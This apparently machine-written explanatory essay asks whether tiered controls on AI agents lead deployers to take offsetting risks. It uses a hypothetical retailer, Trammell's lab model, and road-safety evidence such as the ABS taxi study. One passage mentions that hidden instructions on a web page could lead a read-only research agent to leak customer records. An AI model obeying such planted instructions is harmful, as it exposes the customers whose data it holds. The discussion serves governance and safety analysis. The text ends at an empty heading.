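# Do proportionate controls on AI agents lead deployers to take offsetting risks?

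## Tiered controls and what counts as offsetting them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, editing records or sending payments, as well as producing text. The deployer is the organisation or person who puts an agent to work and decides its tasks, permissions and supervision. Several governance schemes published in 2026 advise deployers to use proportionate controls, also called tiered controls. The deployer sorts agents, or the actions they take, into risk tiers and applies stricter safeguards to higher tiers. For example, an agent that only looks things up might need little more than a login and a usage log, while an agent that moves money needs spending limits, human approvals and an off switch.

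Such controls deliver their full benefit only if deployers keep behaving roughly as they did before. A company that has capped an agent's spending might give it more work or stop reading its logs, which would undo part of the expected reduction in harm. Researchers use the term risk compensation for cases where people take more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer or made it seem so, and they have argued about the size of the effect since the 1970s. Nearly all of that argument concerns injury and illness, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which reviews the human literature before testing language models for the same tendency. Direct evidence on companies that deploy AI agents is scarce.

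### Agents, deployers and controls

A hypothetical online retailer has two agents. Its research agent searches the company's documents and the web, then writes a summary for the employee who asked. It can read but not change anything. Its refund agent reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and sends money back through the payment system.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with tools and instructions, where the model controls the sequence of steps. A simple chatbot falls outside that definition because its model only answers. The retailer could run both of its agents on the same model, bought from the same developer (the company that built the model). The agents differ in their tools, since one has a search function and the other has a function that pays people.

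The retailer is the deployer of both, though other firms may stand between it and the developer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parties in this chain as model developers, platform providers, the firms that build the agent system, suppliers of tools, the deployer and the end users. One company can hold several of these roles. Within the deployer, executives set the permitted uses, a product team designs the approval screen, and a clerk clicks the button. A claim about how "the deployer" responds to a control therefore covers several people, who may respond differently.

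IMDA uses "control" to mean a limit on what an agent can do or how far it can proceed by itself. It names access controls, guardrails and human approvals as the kinds most relevant to agents. An access control might give the refund agent read-only access to the orders database and a single payment function. A guardrail might block any refund larger than the price of the order. An approval rule might hold every refund above $100 until a clerk approves it. IMDA prefers limits that the software enforces, such as withholding a function so the agent cannot call it, over instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent can fail to follow.

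### How deployers set the tiers

OpenAI's guide advises builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it reads or writes, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The research agent's search function would rate low, while its payment function would rate high because it writes, moves money and is awkward to undo. OpenAI recommends human oversight for high-risk actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent's reliability has grown. Because this advice already includes relaxing the control later, it is especially important to say when relaxing it counts as offsetting.

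Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, rates whole agents instead. Its May release sets out four levels of autonomy, each with its own controls.

| Gartner's level | What the agent does | Main controls | In the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Reads defined data; only the person asking sees the output | Scoped data access, login, usage logs, basic tests | The research agent |
| 2. Advise | Drafts and recommends; a human reviews everything and carries it out | Level 1 controls plus accuracy tests, quality evaluations and training on when to rely on the output | A refund agent that drafts decisions for a clerk |
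| 3. Act with approval | Acts after explicit human approval of every action | Strong security tests, approval workflow with audit trail, incident procedures | A refund agent that pays when the clerk approves |
| 4. Act autonomously | Acts within set limits; humans review exceptions, logs and totals | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, rapid rollback, automatic cut-offs, a named owner | A refund agent that pays small claims by itself |

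Gartner argues for the ladder because uniform controls restrict simple agents too much and more autonomous agents too little. It says that excessive restriction slows work and drives staff to build their own tools out of sight. If the retailer applied the refund agent's approval rules to its research agent, an employee would have to wait for a manager's signature to search a handbook. The refund agent, under the research agent's controls, could send payments with only a login and a usage log as safeguards. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents in live use.

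The mechanism is plausible, but the claim is a consultancy's judgement. The release gives no survey, incident count or comparison between firms with uniform and tiered controls, and Gartner sells advice on the subject. It is also unclear how many deployers have tiered controls. Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst behind the release, told CIO Dive that many organisations have either no governance of agents or one blanket policy. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, estimates in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2026) that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy, based on conversations and industry surveys. In an April release, Gartner (2026) reported that only 13% of organisations think their agent governance is right. It also forecast that the average large global company will run over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer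 than 15 in 2025. If that forecast is even roughly right, exposure (how much deployers use agents, and with what reach) will grow enormously whatever happens to controls, so it would be a mistake to treat all of that growth as a response to them.

Singapore's scheme uses two scales where Gartner has one. IMDA separates an agent's action-space (the systems it can reach and what it may do there) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps). Detailed instructions and frequent human involvement lower autonomy, while removing tools or write access shrinks the action-space. The retailer's research agent may have a small action-space but considerable autonomy, since it picks its own searches and nobody watches. A refund agent that follows a fixed procedure and waits for a signature has a larger action-space and little autonomy. These combinations are harder to see on Gartner's scale, where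 an agent's power increases roughly as its supervision decreases.

IMDA then asks deployers to judge impact and likelihood separately. Impact depends on factors such as the business's tolerance for error, access to sensitive data, and whether actions can be reversed. Likelihood depends on autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, contact with outside data, and how much an outside supplier hides. The research agent still poses a risk with read-only access. It can't alter an order, but if it can see customer records and browse the web, hidden instructions on a malicious page could lead it to leak those records. The framework is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, although organisations stay legally accountable for what their agents do.

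Some deployers use tiers of this sort. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent now resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent diagnoses the fault in another 30%, and an engineer approves the fix. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The drug company MSD uses five levels of agency. The lower levels have a lightweight route, and the higher ones open only once an automatic enforcement layer is in place. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* calls for a self-completed checklist for low-risk systems, and for human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch for high-risk ones.

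These are real deployers, but their documents only record the rules they wrote and don't show how staff behave under them. Dayos says it will reconsider automating some of the forbidden actions as safeguards improve, so better safety may lead it to grant agents more autonomy. That can be sensible, but any assessment of offsetting needs to count the risk it adds.

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that static categories, such as fixed tiers, fit agents poorly because an agent's risk can change after it has been classified. The same model may summarise an article in one task and support a clinical decision in the next. A system can also acquire authority that nobody formally gave it. For example, human reviewers came to defer to the scores from credit-scoring tools that were classed as decision support. Engin and Hand propose that organisations track over time who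 actually makes the decision, how independently the system runs, and who answers for the outcome. They also name thresholds to watch for, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

At the retailer, the objection applies most clearly to a Level 2 refund agent. Suppose the clerk accepts 99 of every 100 drafts without reading them. Formally, a human decides each refund and the controls are those for an adviser, but in practice the agent decides nearly all of them. Engin and Hand suggest auditing how often humans override the system, which would reveal the change. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples from finance and medicine and offers no measurements of agent deployers. It also proposes keeping categories as regulatory anchors, partly because constantly shifting rules would leave firms unsure what to do. The criticism seems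 stronger for supervision than for permissions, because an access control keeps the refund agent out of the payroll system even if the clerk grows complacent, while an approval step depends on the clerk reviewing the drafts carefully. Reavis raises a related practical difficulty and leaves open whether an agent should have a single level, since it might reasonably pay $20 without approval but wait for approval at $2,000.

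### Four responses that are easy to confuse

Suppose the retailer now adds a control to its refund agent, a filter that catches many fraudulent claims before payment. Several things could happen next, for different reasons.

The head of customer service sees that losses are down, extends the agent to electronics as well as clothing, and cuts human review from every refund to one in ten. This is risk compensation, also known as the Peltzman effect after the economist Sam Peltzman, because the head of service judged the activity safer and chose to take more risk with it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* cites a 2000 review by the road-safety researcher James Hedlund, who concluded that people compensate in some settings but not in others, depending on whether they notice the measure, what effect they think it has, whether they have a motive to change, and how much control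 they have. By those criteria, the head of service is more likely to compensate than the clerk, who may not know that the filter exists and cannot change the agent's permissions.

A safeguard that repairs damage could encourage offsetting risks, just as one that prevents damage could. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) considers whether a system that can easily undo mistakes will take less care to avoid them. It discusses risk compensation alongside moral hazard, the economic term for taking more risk when someone else bears the consequences. The paper argues the point but does not test it on deployers.

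The clerk still has to approve the refunds that reach the queue, but after several hundred correct proposals, the clerk skims the order details and approves each refund in two seconds. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring a usually reliable system less closely without deliberately choosing to take more risk. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) uses the term "automation bias" in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for the tendency to over-trust automation that has performed reliably. IMDA recommends watching for low override rates and short response times. Both signs are ambiguous, since a clerk overseeing a very accurate agent ought to override it rarely. Planting a few incorrect refunds in the queue would better test whether the clerk is still checking.

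Avoidance means getting around a control because it is burdensome, and it can happen without any change in people's sense of danger. If the filter holds up legitimate claims, a sales employee with an angry customer on the line might connect an unapproved agent to a personal login and issue the refund that way. Gartner's warning about "shadow development" is about this response, and Stanford's oversight measures include finding unapproved software. People can also avoid a control by switching it off or reclassifying an agent into a lower tier.

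Crowding out involves a second party. Suppose the retailer buys its refund agent from a vendor, and a new rule requires the vendor to test every release for fraud. The retailer then cancels its own monthly test. It can do this without believing that refunds have become safer, because it now considers testing the vendor's job. Whether safety suffers depends on how the vendor's test compares with the retailer's. The vendor may have better tools but know nothing about the retailer's return policy.

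A log recording that review time per refund fell by half would not show whether the manager had decided to reduce review or the clerk's attention had drifted. The two causes need different remedies. Making the manager's department pay for losses could change a decision about how much to review, but it would have less effect on a clerk who sincerely believes that the checking is being done.

### The offset share

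To say how much of a control's benefit such responses cancel, one needs a quantity. The offset share is the fraction of the expected reduction in harm that changed behaviour takes away:

*offset share = (actual harm − harm expected with unchanged behaviour) ÷ (harm before − harm expected with unchanged behaviour)*

The offsetting share is the part of the expected reduction in harm that did not happen, divided by the full reduction the control would have achieved if everyone had carried on as before. A share of zero means no offsetting, and 100% means that harm is back to its original level. Above 100%, the control has increased total harm. A negative share means that people became more careful.

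Suppose that before the filter, the refund agent handled 1,000 claims a month and 1% of them ended in harm, such as a payment to a fraudster or a wrongful refusal. The filter halves that rate to 0.5%. The retailer responds by giving the agent 1,400 claims a month with less human review, and the rate rises to 0.6%. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Claims | Harmful | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
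| Before the control | 1,000 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Control, behaviour unchanged | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Control, behaviour changed | 1,400 | 0.6% | 8.4 |

The offset share is (8.4 − 5) ÷ (10 − 5), or 68%. The filter should have prevented five harms, but the retailer's response added back 3.4. The extra 400 claims would have added 2 harms even at the lower rate of 0.5%. The thinner review added the other 1.4 by raising the rate to 0.6% across all 1,400 claims. Splitting the total is useful because greater use and weaker checking call for different responses, and a retailer might welcome greater use but be alarmed by weaker checking.

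Even with an offset of 68%, harm per claim fell from 1% to 0.6% and total harm fell from 10 to 8.4. But total harm can rise even when each claim is safer. If the retailer had gone to 2,000 claims at 0.6%, total harm would have risen to 12. Environmental researchers call this pattern the rebound effect. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and sustainability, cites an average cut of 21% in operational emissions per autonomous vehicle and warns that cheaper, more efficient activity can expand until it offsets or reverses the gain.

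Neither measure shows whether people are better off, because neither counts the value of the extra claims. Customers get their money sooner and staff have time for other work. If each harm costs $500, the additional 3.4 harms cost $1,700, which the 400 extra claims outweigh if each is worth more than $4.25, not counting what the retailer saves on review. If each harm costs $50,000, because the agent is approving something much larger than a refund, each extra claim must be worth more than $425. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* notes that the party who gains from a shortcut may not be the party it harms. A retailer that keeps the savings while its customers bear the wrongful refusals could therefore favor the arrangement even when the total losses exceed the total gains.

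The answer also depends on whether staff errors are counted. Suppose staff used to handle the 400 extra claims by hand and also made errors 1% of the time. The starting total is then 14 harms, the filter alone would have reduced it to 9, and the actual total is still 8.4. The offset share is minus 12%, so moving the claims to the agent made the retailer's refunds slightly safer than they would have been with the filter alone.

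## The argument that safer agents invite riskier use

A retailer that gives its refund agent more claims after installing a fraud filter may be acting sensibly. Each claim the agent handles speeds up service and saves staff time, but carries an expected cost in wrongful payments. The filter lowers that cost, so an economist would expect the retailer to accept more exposure, just as shoppers buy more carrots when the price falls. The argument does not depend on inattention or on any mistake about the danger, since a deployer that measured its risks perfectly would still give its agent more claims.

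Aviation illustrates the argument. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, people would stop flying, so few would die in crashes. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, argues that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would board one and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Making planes safe enough to use therefore raised the number of crashes, although later improvements made each flight much safer.

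### Trammell's model

Trammell's model concerns an AI laboratory that must decide how capable a system to release, or how widely to release it, when the system might cause an existential catastrophe. The model has three quantities:

- *S* is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have done.
- *C* is the capability of the system or the extent of its deployment. At *C* = 0 the lab goes as far as it can without any risk of catastrophe.
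- *k* is the value of staying at *C* = 0, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as zero. It is positive for anyone who would rather live without advanced AI than die from it.

The probability of survival is e^(−C/S). It equals 1 when *C* is zero, falls as the lab pushes *C* up, and rises with more safety work. If nothing goes wrong, the lab receives *C* + *k*. Its expected payoff is the product of the two:

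*expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)*

Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives the lab's best choice:

*−(1/S) × e^(−C/S) × (C + k) + e^(−C/S) = 0, so C + k = S, so C = S − k*

Increasing *C* raises the payoff from success at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The lab keeps raising *C* until the two rates are equal. If *S* is smaller than *k*, even the first increase lowers the chance of survival proportionally more than it raises the payoff, so the lab stays at *C* = 0.

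Substituting the lab's choice into the survival formula gives e^(−(1 − k/S)). When *k* is positive, more safety work shrinks k/S, so the probability of survival falls. The table gives the results for *k* = 1, first with the lab choosing *C* freely and then with *C* capped at 1.

| Safety work *S* | *C* chosen freely | Survival | Lab's payoff | Survival with *C* capped at 1 | Lab's payoff with the cap |
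|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4.07 | 0.90 | 1.81 |

Suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the lab had stayed at *C* = 1, the probability of survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78. The lab instead moves to *C* = 3, and survival drops to 0.47. If harm is measured as the probability of catastrophe, the offset share is about 178%. The lab still prefers the new position because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89.

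The lab's response more than cancels the improvement because *k* is positive. Doubling *S* halves the proportional danger of each further step, so the lab expands until *C* + *k* has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since *k* stays at 1, *C* has to triple, from 1 to 3, and tripling exposure outweighs halving its danger. If *k* were zero, *C* would only double, and survival would stay at 37% however much safety work anyone did. If *k* were negative, meaning that the lab thought life without AI worse than the catastrophe, safety work would raise survival.

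These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Trammell measures *C* in units of the lab's own benefit, so going from 1 to 3 could take far more than three times the deployment. The survival formula is also a convenient choice, but the result can also hold under others. With *k* = 0 and a survival probability of 1 − C²/S, for instance, the lab always chooses a *C* that leaves survival at two thirds. The result depends on whether safety work lets the lab scale up exposure at the same risk. Trammell also leaves out crowding out by assuming that the lab does no safety work that it could cut back. If the lab did such work, the offset could be larger still.

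### Limits on exposure

With *C* capped at 1, the same doubling of safety work raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78, and further work raises it to 0.90. A safeguard alone makes a given level of exposure less risky, but the lab can still choose more exposure. Under the cap it can't, so the whole improvement goes into safety. Trammell therefore suggests policies that raise *S* and limit *C* together.

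Sometimes the activity itself limits how much extra risk people take in response to a safety improvement. Even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money, so airlines have almost nothing to gain by using safety improvements to fly more dangerously. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar result in a model of competing AI companies, which the group built into a web tool with the political scientist Robert Trager. In the model, companies trade safety against performance, and competition pushes them to use a safety breakthrough to outperform their rivals. Once more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, further safety gains do reduce risk. The group notes that a breakthrough might also help researchers raise this limit on performance, which would let companies offset some of the safety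 gains again.

A limit on risk works differently from a limit on exposure. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may run, for example at 1% a month. In Gan's model, a lab that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay at it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. As its safety knowledge grows, it can advance further at the same risk. With Trammell's numbers, a rule that survival must not fall below 61% would let a lab with *S* = 4 go up to *C* = 2. This would prevent survival from falling to 47%, but would forgo the increase to 78%.

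The effect of a tiered scheme depends on how it defines its tiers. If a deployer places an agent according to the risk that remains after safeguards, each new safeguard can move the agent to a lower tier with more permissions, much as under the ceiling. If the tier fixes permissions regardless of safeguards, it works like the cap. A check such as human review makes each action safer but does not limit how many actions the agent takes.

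The cap also has to cover whatever the deployer would otherwise change. When the retailer installed its fraud filter, a limit of 1,000 claims a month would have blocked the extra volume. But because the clerk reviewed fewer claims, the harm rate would still have been 0.6%, resulting in 6 harms instead of the expected 5, an offset share of 20%. Preventing that extra harm would also have required a rule fixing how many claims the clerk reviews.

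A deployer that sets its own cap can also lift it, and it might have more reason to do so as safeguards improve. In the table, obeying the cap lowers the lab's payoff by 0.33 units when *S* is 4 and by 2.26 units when *S* is 10. Permission limits are probably best at preventing risk compensation when someone other than the manager who gains from the agent's extra work has to approve any change.

Where a cap is impractical, a carefully designed safeguard can partly replace it. Trammell recommends safety work that protects the uses people were going to make anyway without making more dangerous uses equally safe. The retailer could train its filter on clothing returns, which the agent already handles. That would make existing refunds safer while giving the head of customer service little reason to extend the agent to electronics.

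### When offsetting should be large

Trammell expects more-than-full offsetting only when two conditions hold. First, the chooser must consider the bad outcome worse than not deploying (positive *k*). Second, fear of the bad outcome must be keeping use far below the level the chooser would pick if safety were no concern.

The first condition is easy to meet, since nearly everyone prefers no refund agent to a ruinous one. The second holds in some cases but not others. Trammell gives the example of heroin, which currently causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its danger deters people from using it. Making it exactly as safe as alcohol might eventually lead to more deaths than alcohol causes now. Motor racing also meets the condition, because a slightly faster car can win the race, but ordinary air travel does not. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety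 Regulations*, reaches a compatible result from a general model of accident losses. In that model, stronger risk aversion enlarges the offset relative to the safeguard's direct effect, because more cautious people have more caution to give up.

People respond to the safety they perceive, which may not match their actual safety. Trammell considers a lab that always believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has. The lab chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *S* = 2 and *k* = 1, it chooses *C* = 3 and believes its chance of survival is 47%, when it is really 22%. Doubling *S* raises *C* to 7 and lowers the actual chance of survival to 17%. The misjudgement makes every choice more dangerous, but safety work lowers the chance of survival even without it.

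Misjudging a particular safeguard can do more damage. Suppose the same lab believes a new filter has raised *S* from 2 to 4 when it has had no effect. The lab raises *C* to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 22%. If *S* really doubles and nobody notices, *C* stays at 1 and survival rises to 78%, the same as under the cap. Trammell therefore favours safety work that people underrate, though he concedes that secret safeguards are seldom practical because the lab has to adopt them. Deployers also know about tiered controls. When an agent is certified as low-risk or fully monitored, the deployer concludes that it has room to expand, and if the label overstates the protection, the expansion is a mistake even by the deployer's own standards.

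Behaviour also takes time to adjust. Until the lab raises *C*, it gets the full benefit of the new safety work, and Trammell gives this lag as one reason offsetting is probably only partial in practice. He warns that the lag also makes offsetting easy to miss, because a study that ends before behaviour changes will not detect it. For AI agents, the lag could vary. An administrator can widen an agent's permissions in minutes, but a company may wait months for a budget round or a clean audit before handing over a new class of work.

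### Do developers hold back at all?

A reader who replied to Trammell's post doubted that AI labs meet the second condition. The reader argued that compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that labs are giving up a lot for safety. If they are already going nearly as fast as they can, they have no caution to relax, and safety work simply reduces risk. The reader thought labs were in this position at the time and might always be.

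The reader accepted that restraint could appear later and that safety work might then weaken it. But in that case the greatest danger might come from one lab that underestimates the risk and presses ahead while the rest wait. Much technical safety research helps people agree on how dangerous systems are, which would make this less likely. On that view, some of the work that raises *S* in Trammell's model also corrects misperceptions, and could reduce risk even where compensation is strong.

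Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought restraint had a good chance of growing. If a system offered enormous benefits along with a large chance of disaster, a lab would hold back from far more than it does today, and each safety improvement would then lead it to do more of what it had been holding back from. He thought it was not obvious either way whether compensation is a serious problem for AI.

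Restraint has since been seriously proposed. Gan cites plans published in 2026 to pause or slow leading labs, and an argument from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that slower capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two. Labs may adopt none of these plans, but if they do, the objection will be much weaker, and offsetting will become more likely as the industry becomes more careful. Modeling Cooperation draws a related conclusion from the model of competing companies. Safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, while among cautious companies only very large improvements are sure to help. The group still thinks a rise in total risk is highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions, whereas Trammell is more inclined to expect one.

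The objection is weaker against deployers, because some of them visibly limit their use of agents. For about 40% of its IT tickets, Dayos either requires an engineer's approval or doesn't use its agent at all. It could take offsetting risks mostly on those tickets, since on the others it could do little except check less. So the restraint condition may hold for one part of a deployer's work and fail for another, and an average across all its agents could hide a strong response in the riskiest part.

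### Safeguards that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, offer a different argument that safeguards can do harm. In their analogy, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so if she gets it she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones. Likewise, if an AI system is bound to fail and grows more powerful until it does, a safeguard that delays the failure makes it more harmful.

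The system in this story becomes more powerful whether or not anyone takes more risk in response to the chalk, and the safeguard only keeps it running for longer. Suppose a company doubles its agent's spending limit every month, starting from $100, until something goes wrong. A failure in the third month can cost up to $400, but if a safeguard delays it to the eighth month, it can cost up to $12,800.

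The argument has three main premises: a serious failure will happen, a more powerful system does more harm when it first fails, and safeguards raise the system's expected power at that point. For AI, Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They consider the replies that safety could improve faster than danger grows, that other measures could limit the damage, and that people should judge the whole sequence of events instead of the first disaster. They answer that safeguards depend on fallible people, that causing damage is much easier than achieving near-perfect safety, and that even a brief lapse becomes disastrous once systems are powerful enough.

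Those answers apply to catastrophe much more than to everyday deployment. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments and using maintenance checklists for aircraft, which don't obviously make the thing they protect more dangerous over time. A reader on the forum LessWrong objects that the central safety measure people argue for is a pause, which is nothing like the chalk. For a deployer, the argument's weak point is its assumption that power keeps growing. If the company had frozen its agent's limit at $400 in the third month, a failure in the eighth would have cost no more than one in the third, and every failure avoided in between would have been a gain. The argument applies best to a deployer that expands an agent's authority each time a month passes without an incident.

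### When the chooser is an ordinary deployer

Trammell notes that his formula could describe anyone weighing a growing benefit against one fixed bad outcome. A company running a refund agent is in a different position, because it loses money on some claims but stays in business and can correct its settings next month. It budgets for expected losses as one cost among others, and that alone can shrink the offset considerably.

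In an example with invented costs, the retailer spends $2 to process each claim, and one claim in 100 ends in a $100 loss. The average cost per claim is therefore $3, and a monthly budget of $3,000 covers 1,000 claims. The filter halves the expected loss per claim from $1 to 50 cents, so the average cost falls to $2.50 and the same budget covers 1,200 claims. With the filter in place, the extra 200 claims raise the number of harms from 5 to 6, an offset share of 20%. If expected losses were the only cost, the budget would cover twice as many claims and the offset would be 100%, as in Trammell's model with *k* = 0.

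Now suppose customers bear $80 of every $100 loss. The retailer's cost per claim falls only from $2.20 to $2.10. A budget of $2,200 then pays for about 1,048 claims, and the offset share is roughly 5%. The offset is small because the retailer is indifferent to its customers' losses and never limited its use of the agent much for their sake. It has probably put too many claims through the agent from the start. Carlsmith similarly argues that deploying a risky system can be rational for a developer while being bad for society, though market pressure, regulation and legal liability can make the company bear some of the harm.

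Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, analyse how much care people take when one person's carelessness also endangers others. They find that a safeguard which makes accidents less severe always reduces care, because people have less to gain from preventing a smaller loss. In one of their examples, where nobody's care affects anyone else, the loss from an accident falls from 10 to 9. People then take less care, the probability of an accident rises from 20% to 30%, and expected losses increase. They are still better off overall, because their savings on precautions exceed the increase in expected losses.

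In another example, each person's risk depends mostly on what others do. The same cut in severity raises the accident probability from 10% to 13%, and everyone's total cost, including the cost of taking care, rises from 1.45 to about 1.54. Each person gains by taking less care but loses more because the others do the same. A payment network shared by many deployers' agents might fit this example better than a retailer and its customers, who do not affect one another so evenly. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a second party to the model, and weak rules backfire when they bind only the firms adapting an AI system.

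According to Hoy and Polborn, safeguards that prevent accidents can make people either more or less careful. Better brakes may give a driver more reason to watch the road, because spotting a hazard now does more good. Rumble strips, which wake a driver who drifts off the road, give drivers less reason to stop and rest. According to Traynor (2003), in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, rules that reduce the loss per accident increase harm to others, while rules that reduce the number of accidents lower it. The rumble strip example suggests that the second claim is too simple, because a measure that prevents accidents can also make people less careful.

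The retailer's filter could work like either the rumble strips or the brakes. If it highlights the suspicious line in a claim and leaves the decision to the clerk, the clerk catches more fraud per minute of review than before. If it blocks most fraud before the clerk sees it, the clerk catches less per minute, and a manager who works out the return on review time has good reason to cut it.

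## The claim that people return to a fixed level of risk

In the models above, the offset share ranges from about 5% to 178%, depending on who bears the losses and what else the activity costs. In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that people adjust their behaviour until the accident rate returns to a level they are willing to accept. Under this theory, called risk homeostasis, the offset share of almost every safeguard would be 100% in the long run. The evidence for and against it comes mostly from drivers, and none of it concerns companies that deploy AI agents.

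### The target and the thermostat

Wilde argues that people weigh the benefits of risky behaviour, such as arriving sooner, against its costs, such as fines and repairs. They also weigh the benefits of caution, such as cheaper insurance, against the time and effort it takes. In his account, people do not try to minimise risk, since a driver could avoid all crashes by never driving but would then get nowhere. Wilde calls the level of risk with the greatest expected net benefit the target level of risk.

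People then compare the risk they perceive with their target. A driver who feels safer than necessary speeds up or pays less attention, and one who feels in too much danger slows down. Everyone's actions over a year produce that year's accident rate, which affects how dangerous the roads seem and how people drive next. The theory describes a whole population over time, so one driver's year without an accident neither supports nor refutes it.

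John Adams, a British geographer, calls a similar model the "risk thermostat". When someone opens a window, a thermostat runs the heater harder until the temperature recovers, and only changing the setting makes a lasting difference. In the model, each person's setting depends on the rewards of taking risks, while the accidents they suffer or see shape their sense of danger. Adams (2007), in *Risk compensation deniers*, points out that British government research on street design invokes risk homeostasis, and that the idea underlies "shared space", which mixes drivers and pedestrians. But ordinary risk compensation, which assumes no fixed target, could also lead drivers to slow down on a street that feels less safe.

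Ordinary risk compensation allows people to offset any share of a safety gain, including none. Wilde's theory predicts that they will offset all of it once they have had time to adjust, whether engineers improve the brakes or the road. It also predicts that people will take enough extra care to cancel out a new danger. On this theory, only a measure that changes the target level of risk can have a lasting effect on the accident rate. Wilde recommends rewarding people for staying free of accidents, and *Safety Incentive Programmes* (Wilde, 2011) reports that such schemes reduce accident losses and usually save companies more than they cost. The advice is useful, but the schemes' success does little to confirm the theory, because the cost-benefit models in the previous section also predict that a bonus for avoiding accidents would make people more careful.

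### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

The defenders' best evidence comes from a taxi experiment on anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop a car's wheels from locking under hard braking. This helps the driver keep control and usually shortens the stopping distance. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without ABS. Random assignment matters because people who choose safer cars may drive differently from people who don't. German insurers, for instance, found higher crash rates among cars with ABS, possibly because riskier drivers were buying them.

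The researchers predicted from Wilde's theory that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run, because it does not change how much risk drivers accept. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, then data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall reduction. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including overestimating how much ABS helped in some conditions and paying less attention because they felt safer.

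This is strong evidence that drivers used up some of the benefit, but weaker evidence that they used up all of it. Leonard Evans (1991), in *User responses to changes in traffic systems*, notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it prevented. On that reading, total harm fell, though by less than engineers would have expected, so the offset share was below 100%.

The expected benefit was also small. An analysis of German crashes had predicted that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. If two groups of taxis would each have had 400 crashes without ABS, a 10% improvement would mean 40 fewer in the group with ABS, while chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about 28. A study of that size could easily fail to show whether drivers had offset all of the benefit or only half.

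Taxi drivers, like the clerk at the retailer, use equipment that someone else chose. But a driver can speed up or brake later, whereas the clerk cannot give the refund agent more claims or wider permissions. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and colleagues suggest that some tests find no return to the old level of risk because participants have no way to restore it. Participants in their own simulation did have a way, and they overcompensated on specific driver behaviours. This supports a strong response when people have room to adjust, but the participants could not be injured in a simulated crash, and overcompensating on some behaviours does not establish that total risk returned to a target.

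### Sweden changes sides

In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, and road deaths fell sharply. According to Wilde, the improvement lasted about 18 months before deaths returned to their earlier trend. The case for the theory in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a published debate by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, is that drivers at first took more care than the new arrangement required, then relaxed as they learned that it was less dangerous than they had thought. Deaths also fell substantially in Iceland after it made the same change.

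The episode shows that people can respond strongly to a danger they perceive. But driving on the right is not obviously more or less dangerous than driving on the left once drivers are used to it, so almost any theory in which people learn from experience would predict a return to roughly the old death rate. A better test of homeostasis would be a change that makes driving permanently safer at any given speed and level of care, as ABS was supposed to do.

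In the first two months, fatal accidents were far below average, but the total number of accidents was about average. Accidents seem to have been less deadly, so whether the accident rate "fell" depends on whether one counts all accidents or only fatal ones.

### The rebuttals

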